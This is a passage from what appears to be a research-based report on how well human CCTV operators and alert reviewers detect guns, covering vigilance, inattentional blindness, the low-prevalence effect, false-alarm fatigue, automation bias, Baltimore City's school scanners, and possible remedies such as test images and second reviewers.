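The novices and generalists got worse as the session went on. The specialists kept up their performance for the first hour and then improved. Perhaps they were learning what was normal for the site. Control room managers also described this kind of learning to Darker, Gale and colleagues in *Can CCTV Reliably Detect Gun Crime?* (2007). One manager said that an operator needs about 12 months to learn what is normal in each area.

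### The 20-minute claim

Companies that sell video analysis often claim that people watching two or more monitors miss up to 45% of the activity on screen after 12 minutes and up to 95% after 22 minutes.

Those figures are usually cited to "Buyer Beware", a 2002 article by T. Ainsworth in the Australian trade magazine *Security Oz*. The 95% does not seem to come from any published experiment. Mary Green made a milder claim in her 1999 guide to security technology for American schools, written for the National Institute of Justice. She wrote that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching monitors. She referred to tests at Sandia National Laboratories about 20 years earlier, but gave no percentage of missed events.

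The experiments with known results contradict the claim that people watching CCTV catch only 5% of targets after the first 20 minutes. In the study by Donald and colleagues, specialists, generalists and novices detected 50% of targets in a session of more than an hour, even though their detection was far from perfect at the start. If they had caught everything for the first 20 minutes and 5% after that, with targets spread evenly, they would have detected (20 + 0.05 × 40) ÷ 60, or about 37%, over an hour, and less in a longer session.

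The experiment by Näsholm and colleagues contradicts the claim even more strongly. Half of the participants watched 42 minutes of footage of an alley in which almost nothing happened before a quarrel, an apparent drug deal and a bicycle theft. Only five of the 176 people in the whole study did not mention this incident, and the researchers excluded them for not following instructions. Even if all five watched the long version, about 94% of its viewers noticed something.

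Read charitably, "activity" could mean everything that moves on a wall of screens. An operator with a dozen monitors certainly misses most of that, but this is true from the first minute. Good evidence supports the more modest claim that attention fades during a watch. Darker and colleagues put the limit of effective vigilance at about an hour, far less than an operator's shift.

### The woman with the parcel

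It is fairly easy to notice a quarrel in front of the camera after 42 uneventful minutes. Näsholm and colleagues were more interested in a second event, which happened while people were busy watching the quarrel.

One experiment tested 84 infantry soldiers who monitored CCTV as part of their duties and 87 students and university staff who had never done so. Each person watched one clip, lasting either nearly 43 minutes or nearly two minutes, on a single screen. They described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the way to the scene. About 30 seconds into the main incident, a woman entered at the back of the picture and stayed in view for nine seconds. In one version she put a parcel on the ground, looked into the camera and left. In the other she wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder.

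Afterwards, 55% of those who were shown the parcel version and 79% of those who were shown the pirate version could not report and correctly describe the woman. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to see something in plain view because they are attending to something else. The next table gives the results for the parcel, which resembles a real security threat more than the pirate does.

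| Failed to report the woman with the parcel | Short clip | Long clip |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 57% | 64% |
| Novices | 59% | 41% |

Each figure comes from 21 or 22 people, so a few different answers would change it a lot. Neither the length of the clip nor experience made a statistically significant difference. It is a little surprising, given Mackworth's results, that 41 more minutes of watching had no such effect, but the quarrel may have made everyone more alert shortly before the woman arrived.

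Many participants who did not report the woman with the parcel had still noticed someone in the background. When the researchers accepted any mention of a person there, the share counted as having missed her fell from 55% to 24%. One participant described "a man with a saxophone". This is only partly reassuring for a control room, because an operator who sees a figure in the background but not what it is carrying has no reason to call anyone.

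Participants did worse in their live commentaries than on the later questions, with 70% failing to correctly report the woman with the parcel. Some may have seen her but been too busy describing the quarrel to mention her, and the later questions may have jogged other people's memories. The live commentaries are the better guide to what a control room would have done at the time, because operators don't have a questionnaire to prompt them before the decision whether to send police.

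Before the main study, the researchers showed the short clips to 20 people and told them to look for the woman or the pirate. All 20 found her, so the picture was clear enough. Participants in the main study who missed her did so because nothing had directed their attention to the back of the alley. An alert can direct attention there, but only if the detector has found something. The experiment could not measure false reports of a second person, because every clip contained one.

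The study also doesn't settle whether experience helps. The soldiers had an average of five years of CCTV duty, but at four hours a month that was only about 250 hours, little more than six weeks of full-time work. They had also learned the job in a military setting, which was unrelated to the alley they watched in the experiment. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that experience may teach people what to look for in one setting without helping much in another, which could explain why the specialists in Donald's study performed better.

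### Can people spot a gun?

People, like software, spot a visible gun more easily than a hidden one. For *Exploring Essential Skills of CCTV Operators*, Blechko, Darker and Gale filmed 12 men carrying either a gun or a harmless object, such as a two-litre bottle, sometimes in plain view and sometimes hidden on the body. Eight university staff then watched 72 clips with a gun and 216 without and, after each clip, rated whether the man had a gun. They detected more of the guns and raised fewer false alarms when the object was in view. The researchers did not publish the percentages.

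Even those percentages would overstate how well a control room operator would do. Every clip showed one man who might be armed, and the observers knew they had to judge whether he was. A quarter of the clips contained a gun, whereas operators may go years without seeing one, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In later work the same team compared trained operators with lay people on hidden guns, measuring how well each group could tell a gun carrier from a bottle carrier. The measure is called sensitivity, and in its simplest form it is

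sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Zero means that people say "gun" equally often whether or not one is there. If they said it for 30% of the guns and 40% of the bottles, the result would be −0.52 − (−0.25) = −0.27, slightly worse than guessing.

In *Potential Applications of Affective Computing in the Surveillance Work of CCTV Operators*, Blechko, Darker and Gale report that sensitivity to hidden guns was consistently below zero for both groups. They think the observers were reading the men's emotions. The more anxious a man became when carrying a gun, the more often people said he had one. But *Skills in detecting gun carrying from CCTV* (Blechko, Darker and Gale, 2008) found that this anxiety was unrelated to sensitivity, so it apparently did not help observers tell a gun from a bottle. They may have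 picked out nervous men whatever the men had under their jackets, in which case police who relied on such judgements would stop many nervous people who were unarmed.

Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues, in *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (2025), describe detection in the 2008 experiment as average, though the researchers who ran the experiment described it as worse than that. They also report no significant difference between operators and lay people. The statistics they quote are consistent with two groups of eight, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

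The review checked 14,812 records and found only four studies that met its criteria. All four used video to compare trained people with lay people, and none tested whether somebody watching a bank of live screens notices a gun in plain view. Results for hidden objects were poor in almost every case. In one experiment by Sweet and colleagues, police officers and students did slightly better than chance at telling whether a man had a concealed handgun. In another, they correctly identified which of two people had a dangerous device in his backpack 50% of the time. The officers in that study averaged more than 14 years of service.

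Police were modestly better than the public at recognising that a crime was about to happen. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson stopped or blanked out CCTV clips and asked people to judge what would come next. Police officers scored 55.7% and members of the public 49.6%, according to Adiarte and colleagues. Experience may therefore help people read a situation, even though it doesn't let them see a weapon hidden under a coat.

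There is evidence from real control rooms that operators do find guns. Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008) write in *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection* that operators can do this but have a limited capacity for surveillance. In earlier interviews by Darker and colleagues, two of the eight operators had found guns without being prompted, five times in total, and the researchers could watch recordings of four of those incidents.

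In one case an operator had zoomed in on four boys of about 12 or 13 in a shopping street. One of them briefly pulled what looked like a BB gun from his waistband as he hurried across the road. In another, an operator inspecting people one by one came to a man with a limp who was holding something gun-shaped, tightly wrapped in a black bin liner. In the third, boys on a park bench were passing round a gun, probably a plastic imitation, which came into view only after the operator had watched them for a few minutes.

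Software could easily miss both guns, because the first was out for only a moment and the second stayed covered. The operator found them by choosing people to look at, moving the camera and staying with them, rather than waiting for something to happen on a fixed screen. This suggests that a watcher can add most to a detector by actively searching.

But the five cases are successes that operators remembered, and there's no count of the guns they missed or the people they followed for nothing. The reasons for choosing somebody could also be weak. The reasons listed for choosing the boys in the street were hooded tops, tracksuits and being out without an adult in the middle of the day. Formal training gave operators little guidance on whom to watch. British operators had to take a 30-hour course, but only one hour dealt with body language and signs of criminal intent, and none of the in-house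 training covered the subject.

### More screens and less time

The alley experiment and the gun clips showed people one picture at a time. CCTV operators more usually watch several at once, and Tickner and Poulton tested this arrangement in *Monitoring up to 16 Synthetic Television Pictures Showing a Great Deal of Movement* (1973). They found that people detected less as the number of pictures and the amount of movement increased. With more pictures, people have less time to look at each. Movement makes detection harder still because it draws the eye, and nearly all movement in a busy street is harmless.

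Darker and colleagues recorded the equipment and staff of four British control rooms in 2005 and 2006:

| Control room | Cameras | Monitors | Operators | Cameras per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 24 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 172 | 20 | 3 | 57 |
| C | 199 | 30 | 8 | 25 |
| D | 240 | 60 | 5 | 48 |

If each monitor in control room D shows one camera, a quarter of the cameras are on display at any time. If each operator looks at 12 monitors in turn, for five seconds each, every monitor gets one glance a minute. When a gun is visible on a monitor for ten seconds, a glance will overlap with it about a quarter of the time, since the glance can begin up to five seconds before the gun appears or at any point in the ten seconds after. The chance that an operator looks at the right picture while the gun is visible is therefore about 6%. If operators recognise half of what they look at, as the participants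 in Donald's study did, the chance that one of them recognises the gun is about 3%.

Real operators watch the places where trouble is likely rather than scanning so mechanically, and people running from a gun would catch their attention even if the gun did not. The true figure could therefore be several times higher. But even a perfectly alert operator would miss most brief events in a room like this.

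When several things happen at once, the operator must also listen to the radio, remember a suspect's description and guide officers to the right street. Donald notes in *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance* that sustained monitoring alone places considerable demands on attention and working memory. Talking to a patrol competes for the same attention and memory. An operator following a fight on one screen can miss another event, possibly on a different monitor, just as the people who described a stolen bicycle missed the parcel.

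Quiet shifts cause the opposite problem, because operators have little to keep them engaged. Busier screens may well keep them awake, until there is too much to follow. Adding cameras may therefore help on a quiet night shift but overload operators on a busy Saturday evening, though a control room usually has the same number of cameras on both shifts.

SNCF operators have far more cameras to watch than anyone in these experiments. The Comité d'évaluation counts about 20,000 cameras in stations and 50,000 on trains. If "a few dozen" operators means 50, and all of them were on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras. With 12 monitors each, they could display 600 pictures at a time, less than 1% of the total. To match even control room D's ratio of cameras to operators, SNCF would need nearly 1,500 operators on duty at all hours.

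### Watching beside a detector

Nobody is looking at most of SNCF's cameras, so a detector there can disrupt little of the watching that operators do without alerts. It could disrupt more in a town with 31 cameras and two attentive operators.

People tend to check a machine less when it usually works, which researchers call automation-induced complacency. In the best-known experiment, from aviation research, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993) had people simultaneously steer, manage fuel and supervise an automatic system in a simple flight simulation. The system was supposed to detect and correct engine faults, but it sometimes failed, and people had to notice the fault themselves. They caught about 33% of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing.

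The difference largely disappeared when participants had no job other than supervising the system. They had apparently been shifting attention from the automated task to the two they had to do by hand. "Complacency" is perhaps an unfair name for this, because looking elsewhere is a sensible use of limited attention when a machine handles nearly every fault. The risk is that people may not notice when the machine misses something important.

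The lesson probably carries over to CCTV, because operators nearly always have other tasks. When software rarely raises an alert, operators can assume nothing is there and watch less. When it raises too many, dealing with them takes up the operators' time, as in Cannes, where an alarm every 30 seconds left no time for unprompted watching. However, few experiments have tested people watching live video alongside a gun detector, and engine gauges are much simpler than a street, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown.

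A rough calculation shows when it would matter. Suppose watchers alone catch 30% of visible guns, and that after the town installs a detector they catch only 10% of those it misses. If the detector's recall is *R*, the two together catch

*R* + (1 − *R*) × 0.10

With a recall of 60%, the detector and the watchers together find 64% of the guns, more than twice what the watchers found alone. With a recall of 15%, they find 23.5%, so the town would find fewer guns with the software than without it. The break-even point is a recall of about 22%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the guns the detector misses are no harder for people to see. In practice they often will be harder, since a small or blurred gun is difficult for both to detect.

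The simplest step a control room can take is to give watching and reviewing to different people, so that a queue of alerts doesn't pull the watcher away from the screens. Where there are too few staff, they can take turns at each job. But checking alerts doesn't give them a break from watching, because it also needs close visual attention, much like the tasks with letters and numbers that Helton and Russell gave people instead of a rest. Real breaks cost money because somebody else has to cover the screens.

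The watcher's instructions also matter. Telling someone to keep an eye on 48 cameras encourages the even, shallow scanning assumed in the earlier calculation. Watchers would probably do better searching a few places where the software is weak, such as dark corners, distant entrances and crowds in which arms and bags hide hands. They could follow people for longer than a single frame and turn the camera for another view. They need to know the site to do this, and the evidence that experience helps is strongest for site knowledge. They also need some discipline to avoid singling people out by age or clothing, such as teenagers in hooded tops.

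Another option, which Donald studied, is to insert artificial targets into the video. These give operators something to find on a shift when nothing else happens, and recording how many they find would give a hit rate. Operators could become very good at spotting inserted graphics without getting any better at spotting guns, so some of the targets should be real people carrying dummy weapons past a camera. If the detector runs on the same camera, the test also shows which dummy weapons the operator catches after the software has missed them.

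## Experiments on people checking automated alerts

Reviewing alerts is easier than watching live video in one respect, because the software has already chosen which picture to check and when. But nearly all the pictures are harmless, and after a few hundred false alerts for objects such as umbrellas, a reviewer may dismiss the next long dark object without looking closely. Researchers have studied this kind of work mostly at airport X-ray machines, in air traffic control, and with simple displays on a computer screen. None of the experiments described here used gun alerts from cameras, so their percentages are a poor guide to any particular control room, but the experiments show which mistakes to expect.

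### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that nothing was there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2007 Wolfe's team found it again with realistic X-ray pictures of luggage. People missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when only 2% did.

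Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested newly trained airport screeners because laboratory volunteers have little at stake (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). The screeners checked X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were common only in the fourth set. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

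Experienced specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in that routine work, where few cases have cancer, which was a larger share than they missed when half the cases had it.

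People seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a screening game with 78 banned items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been the least familiar, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The result is still worrying for gun alerts, because perhaps only one in 10,000 of the images that ZeroEyes' analysts check shows a gun.

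Prevalence is the share of footage that shows a gun for someone watching footage, but the share of alerts that show one for someone reviewing alerts. The share of alerts is the detector's precision, so a more precise detector saves reviewers time and should also make them better at recognising a real gun.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner and partly because they want more evidence before saying "yes". A box around the suspected gun removes most of the searching, but two experiments summarised in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) suggest that reviewers would still miss more guns when guns are rare. Taylor and colleagues eliminated the effect by asking people only to pick the item that looked most like the target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked people to decide whether the item they had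 picked was the target, the effect came back. Their task is perhaps the closest laboratory match to the reviewer's job, because a gun detector picks out the most gun-like object and the reviewer decides whether it is a gun.

Habit and inattention also contribute to misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get used to answering "nothing there" and press the button too quickly. People could catch such mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer, so an "undo" button might help reviewers and would be very easy to add. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the displays and attribute most misses to mind wandering. If that also holds for reviewers, they dismiss some guns because their attention lapses, and telling them to be less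 strict won't prevent those misses.

The low prevalence effect also occurs in moving displays, which resemble video more than X-ray images do. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that stopping the search too early does not explain the effect in these displays.

### Strict reviewers and tired ones

As targets become rarer, people usually say "yes" less often, which lowers both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Signal detection theory explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. It assumes that each picture looks more or less gun-like to the reviewer. Real guns look more gun-like on average than harmless objects, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity measure from the gun-carrying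 experiments, usually written d′ ("d-prime"). The reviewer says "yes" to every picture that looks more gun-like than a certain level, called the criterion.

In an invented example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 gets 1,000 alerts, five of which show real guns. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the averages for guns and harmless objects, 1.25 units from each. On the normal curve, 89.4% of the guns and 10.6% of the harmless objects are above that point, so the reviewer accepts about 4.5 of the five guns and about 105 of the 995 false alerts. If the criterion moves up by one unit, the shares fall to 59.9% and 1.2%, and the reviewer accepts about three guns and about 12 false alerts.

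| Reviewer | Guns accepted, of 5 | False alerts accepted, of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion | 4.5 | 105 |
| Criterion stricter by one unit | 3.0 | 12 |
| Neutral criterion, but d′ down to 1.5 | 3.9 | 225 |
| Stricter criterion and d′ down to 1.5 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Neutral criterion, but 31% of alerts unread | 3.1 | 73 |

Compared with the neutral reviewer, the stricter reviewer in the second row prevents about 93 needless responses but dismisses about 1.5 more guns. That does less harm overall if ignoring a real gun is less than about 63 times as bad as a needless response. A school that considers it 20 times as bad should prefer the strict reviewer, and one that considers it 99 times as bad should prefer the neutral one. Becoming stricter when guns are rare can therefore be reasonable, but reviewers may gradually do so without anyone having decided how the two harms compare.

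Fatigue is different because it can lower sensitivity. In the third row, the reviewer dismisses more guns and also accepts twice as many false alerts. The last row uses the share of alarms that officers in Cannes left unprocessed. Leaving alerts unread reduces the number of both guns and false alerts accepted, as stricter reviewing would, but it is as likely to miss clear pictures of guns as doubtful ones.

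A manager who sees only that reviewers accept fewer alerts than last month can't tell which of these causes is responsible. To find out, the manager needs to mix in test alerts known to show guns or harmless objects, such as umbrellas, and record which ones nobody opened. If reviewers accept fewer of both, they have probably become stricter. If they accept fewer guns but more harmless objects, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

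### Alarms that are usually wrong

People say "no" more often when what they are looking for is rare. They also do so after a history of false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described people who responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true, a habit known as probability matching.

Matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability makes little sense for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 30 alarms in 100 are true and a person responds to 30 at random, about nine responses will be to true alarms and 21 will be wasted. That person should respond to all 100 if the main concern is misses, or to none if it is wasted effort. But a reviewer can look at the picture, and a perfect reviewer would also accept exactly 30. A matching response rate may therefore reflect careful checking, guessing or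 something in between.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured speed and accuracy as well. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and each of the others had a spoken alarm that was perfect, gave many false alarms or missed most of the out-of-range readings. The researchers told them which kind of error to expect. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials.

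| Alarm | Sensitivity (d′) | Time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than those with no alarm. They still heeded the alarms, accepting 93% of the true ones, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, about four times as long as students with the perfect system, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even after checking, they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

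The group whose alarm missed most failures responded to true alarms as fast as the group with a perfect alarm. They also kept watching the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, compared with 33% in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, where a steady, mostly reliable system did the monitoring. The students probably did better because they knew their alarm missed four failures in five. Staff in a control room whose supplier advertises 90% recall get no such warning.

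The experiment has limits as a model of camera review because failures happened in half of the trials and each group had only eight students, one of whom the researchers excluded for poor tracking. But the delay is relevant to gun alerts, where a cautious reviewer may take seconds that a school needs to lock its doors.

### Airport screeners who ignored true alarms

The clearest evidence of professionals dismissing true alarms comes from *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), in which 122 airport screeners examined simulated X-ray images of cabin bags. Software drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag contained a threat. This resembles checking a camera alert more than the gauge task does, because the screener judges a marked object in a picture. The figures for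 the three versions of the software are in *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss aviation security research centre.

| Simulated software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
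| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, as Bliss and colleagues would have expected. The screeners accepted more of the true alarms than of the false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. They were also good at clearing false alarms. Although the first version flagged a fifth of harmless bags, they ended up with about as many false alarms as with the versions that flagged a twentieth.

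Screeners did worst on bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and can look like any harmless organic mass. With the first version, they ignored about half of the true alarms for bare explosives. The software alone would have sent 86% of these bags for a search, but screeners checking its alarms sent fewer. They found 79% to 88% of complete bombs, whichever version they had. A history of false alarms seems to do the most damage when screeners can't tell from the image alone whether a threat is real. For a camera, that would mean a small, dark or half-hidden pistol.

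At a real checkpoint, the alarms would be wrong more often than in the experiment. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of X-ray images contain real or simulated explosives. If the share is 1.5%, the first version's alarms would be right about 6% of the time, compared with 30% in the experiment.

Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions when fewer than half the alarms are correct, and CASRA says the instruction should be to send every flagged bag for a further search. This takes the decision away from the screener who has learned to distrust the alarm. An airport can do this if the software flags about 5% of bags, because a search takes a few minutes and harms nobody. Sending police to every camera alert would be unworkable, but a control room could require a further check, such as watching the next few seconds of video, before anyone dismisses a doubtful picture.

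### Controllers who kept responding

Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this cry-wolf effect during real work, using radar records of 497 alerts from five American control facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often.

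The records suggest one reason is that controllers were already following the aircraft and knew where each was going, so they often acted before the alert came. Someone in a remote centre whose screen is blank until an alert arrives doesn't know what was happening beforehand and must rely much more on the alert. Reviewers who also watch the site might be less prone to the effect, although they would have less time for each alert.

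More than half of the controllers' alerts were also true, a far higher share than most gun detectors achieve. The share can be much lower, even in aviation. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa that gave 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of them false. The American result shows that people can tolerate alarms that are wrong about half the time, at least when they have other information, but it is weak evidence about how people respond to alarms that are wrong 99 times in 100.

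### Accepting what the software flags

People can also trust software too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe over-reliance on automation as a recognised cause of bad outcomes. This automation bias increases the false alarms that reach the police, as when a reviewer accepts a picture of an umbrella because the software labelled it a gun. Alert fatigue increases misses, because a tired or jaded reviewer dismisses a real gun or never opens the alert.

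If the software's label makes the reviewer's criterion one unit looser than neutral in the invented example, the reviewer will catch 4.9 of the five guns but also pass on about 400 false alerts. Telling this reviewer to be more sceptical would help, but telling a tired reviewer the same thing would make them dismiss even more guns. Control-room managers therefore need to know whether the label or fatigue is causing the errors before they retrain anyone.

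Accepting a false alarm doesn't prove bias. The ZeroEyes analyst who accepted the clarinet may have been following a policy of passing on doubtful pictures. Students in the gauge experiment accepted 35% of false alarms, but they might have misread some of those gauges without an alarm too. To measure bias, a company could show reviewers the same pictures with and without the green box and the word "gun". If reviewers accept more umbrellas when the box and word are there, the software influenced them.

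The kind of mistake a reviewer makes probably depends on their experience with alerts. Someone who dismisses hundreds of false alerts a day may be more likely to dismiss a real one, while a school principal who rarely gets an alert may be more likely to believe a false one.

Automation bias can also cause misses when people look only where the software points. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners and included 99 in the analysis. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images in two blocks, with 15 seconds per image. The software flagged 75% of the bombs. One group also saw false alarms on harmless bags. A second group saw alarms that marked the wrong part of a bag containing a gun or knife, which the researchers call miscues. A third group saw both.

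The knife detection rate was about eight percentage points lower among screeners with miscues. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to see in an X-ray. The instructions had warned screeners that a bag with a false alarm might also have a gun or knife somewhere else in it, but the warning didn't prevent the misses. All three groups detected bombs about equally well, at 90% to 93%. They also reported the same level of trust in the software, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

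The same thing could happen with a camera alert if the software draws a box around a tripod while a man at the edge of the picture holds a pistol. That risk gives some support to SNCF's preference for unmarked images, though reviewers then have to search the whole picture, as they did in Cannes. A compromise would be to show the unmarked picture for a second or two before the box appears. None of these experiments tested that, and the delay would matter in a real attack.

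### Baltimore City's school entrances

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, has 53 of Evolv's entrance scanners in 27 high schools. According to WCBM, a local radio station, the district told a city council hearing that the scanners had processed about 14,000 entries each morning in a pilot and that about 30% had triggered an alert. Most alerts were for harmless items such as laptops, glasses cases and water bottles. The scanners detected no guns in one school year and, by the hearing, one BB gun in the next. WCBM puts the cost at $5.5 million over four years.

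At those rates, staff would have about 4,200 alerts to check each morning, or around 750,000 in a 180-day school year. If the entries were spread evenly over all 53 scanners, each would raise 79 alerts a morning. With students arriving over 40 minutes, each scanner would raise one alert every 30 seconds, about the same pace as in Cannes.

An earlier pilot in six of the city's schools produced more finds. The scanners checked people more than 73,000 times and raised over 17,500 alerts, which led staff to ten weapons, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*. That is about 0.06% of the alerts, or one in 1,750, not the 1% the article gives. In a pilot in New York's subway, the same company's scanners found 12 knives and gave 118 false positives, ArcaMax reports. About one alert in 11 there led to a knife, which gives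 guards much more reason to keep looking carefully.

Baltimore's figures show that the conditions for alert fatigue exist, but they don't measure how well staff search the bags. If staff find no guns in a year, it may be because nobody brought one, because students who carry guns avoided the scanners, or because a scanner or a member of staff missed one. Bag searches have an advantage over camera review because opening a bag can settle whether it holds a gun, however unclear the scanner's image is. That advantage disappears if repeated false alarms from laptops lead staff to wave students through without searching. The district could test the screening by having an adult carry a dummy gun through in a school bag and checking whether anyone finds it.

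The district knew about the false alarms before it bought more scanners. Its chief operating officer, Lynette Washington, told WMAR that Evolv had discussed possible limitations with the district and that "we also experienced them." Students now take laptops, binders, umbrellas and metal glasses cases out of their bags before walking through, according to Government Technology. This reduces false alarms, but Ethan Eblaghie, a student at one of the schools, worried that someone could hide a knife in a binder that the scanner never checks. Staff could prevent that by opening the binders, but they would lose some of the time saved by having fewer alarms.

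### Testing the remedies

Airports already add stored X-rays of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, then tell the screener that the threat was fictitious. With this system, called threat image projection, 2% to 4% of bags appear to contain something prohibited, according to CASRA. Airports use it mainly to train and assess staff, but it may also make them better at finding real threats.

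Becker and colleagues tested that idea with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T and pointed it out after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later version with eye tracking and two possible targets, the extra displays raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and did not depend on the feedback.

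When all the extra displays contained one of the two possible letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Test images of soldiers' rifles might therefore do little to help reviewers detect pistols. A useful set of test images would include the small, blurred and half-covered handguns that real cameras record.

Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe's team had earlier tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Motivation might also matter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback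 reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both measures worked, though an employer probably couldn't keep giving professional reviewers false feedback after they found out.

In the invented example, adding 47 test images to the 1,000 alerts would raise the share that show guns from 0.5% to about 5%, for less than 5% more work. The software would have to keep accepted test images from reaching the police, and tell reviewers immediately that an image was a test so that they don't get used to thinking "it's probably a test". The tests would also measure how many flagged guns the reviewers dismiss.

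A second reviewer is a more familiar safeguard, but Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. The benefit depends heavily on which alerts the second person sees. Suppose that a second neutral reviewer checks only the 110 or so alerts that the first has accepted, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they pass on four of the five guns and about 11 false alerts. That is more guns and fewer false alerts than the single strict reviewer passes on, for 11% more checking. The second reviewer also sees a gun in about 4% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% for the first, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

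Having the second person recheck the dismissed alerts instead would mean looking at 890 pictures to find an average of about 0.5 missed guns. In practice the two reviewers' mistakes are not independent, since an umbrella that fools one person may well fool the next. A second reviewer can still catch errors, as at Kenwood, where the district's reviewers rejected a picture that Omnilert's staff had accepted. This is likely to work best if the second reviewer doesn't treat the first one's acceptance as proof.

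None of these experiments tested ranking alerts by confidence, so the case for it rests on reasoning. If a queue is too long to finish, it's better to leave the least likely alerts until last than to leave a random third unchecked. Suppose the top 100 of the 1,000 alerts contain four of the five guns. One in 25 of those alerts is real, compared with one in 900 of the rest. Reviewers would probably take the first group more seriously, as the airport screeners did with the more reliable software. But they would have even less reason to look carefully at the second group, which contains the fifth gun. Ranking also works only if the scores are informative. The Kenwood lawsuit alleges that a crisp packet received a score of 90%, which would put it near the top of the queue.

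Rotating staff addresses fatigue more directly. Huegli and colleagues note that European rules require X-ray screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. The rule exists because attention fades with time, as it does when people watch CCTV, but it doesn't show that 20 minutes is the right limit for checking camera alerts. Using the same schedule for camera alerts would also require three people for every two seats.

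Limiting the number of alerts per reviewer would have made the work in Cannes possible. An officer there received about 950 alerts in a typical shift, so a limit of 200 would have required five officers instead of one. But if one alert in 200 is real, dividing the alerts among five officers doesn't change that proportion, so the low-prevalence effect remains. A town that can't pay for five officers would have to raise the confidence threshold or run the software on fewer cameras to stay within the limit, and either change could mean missing more guns.
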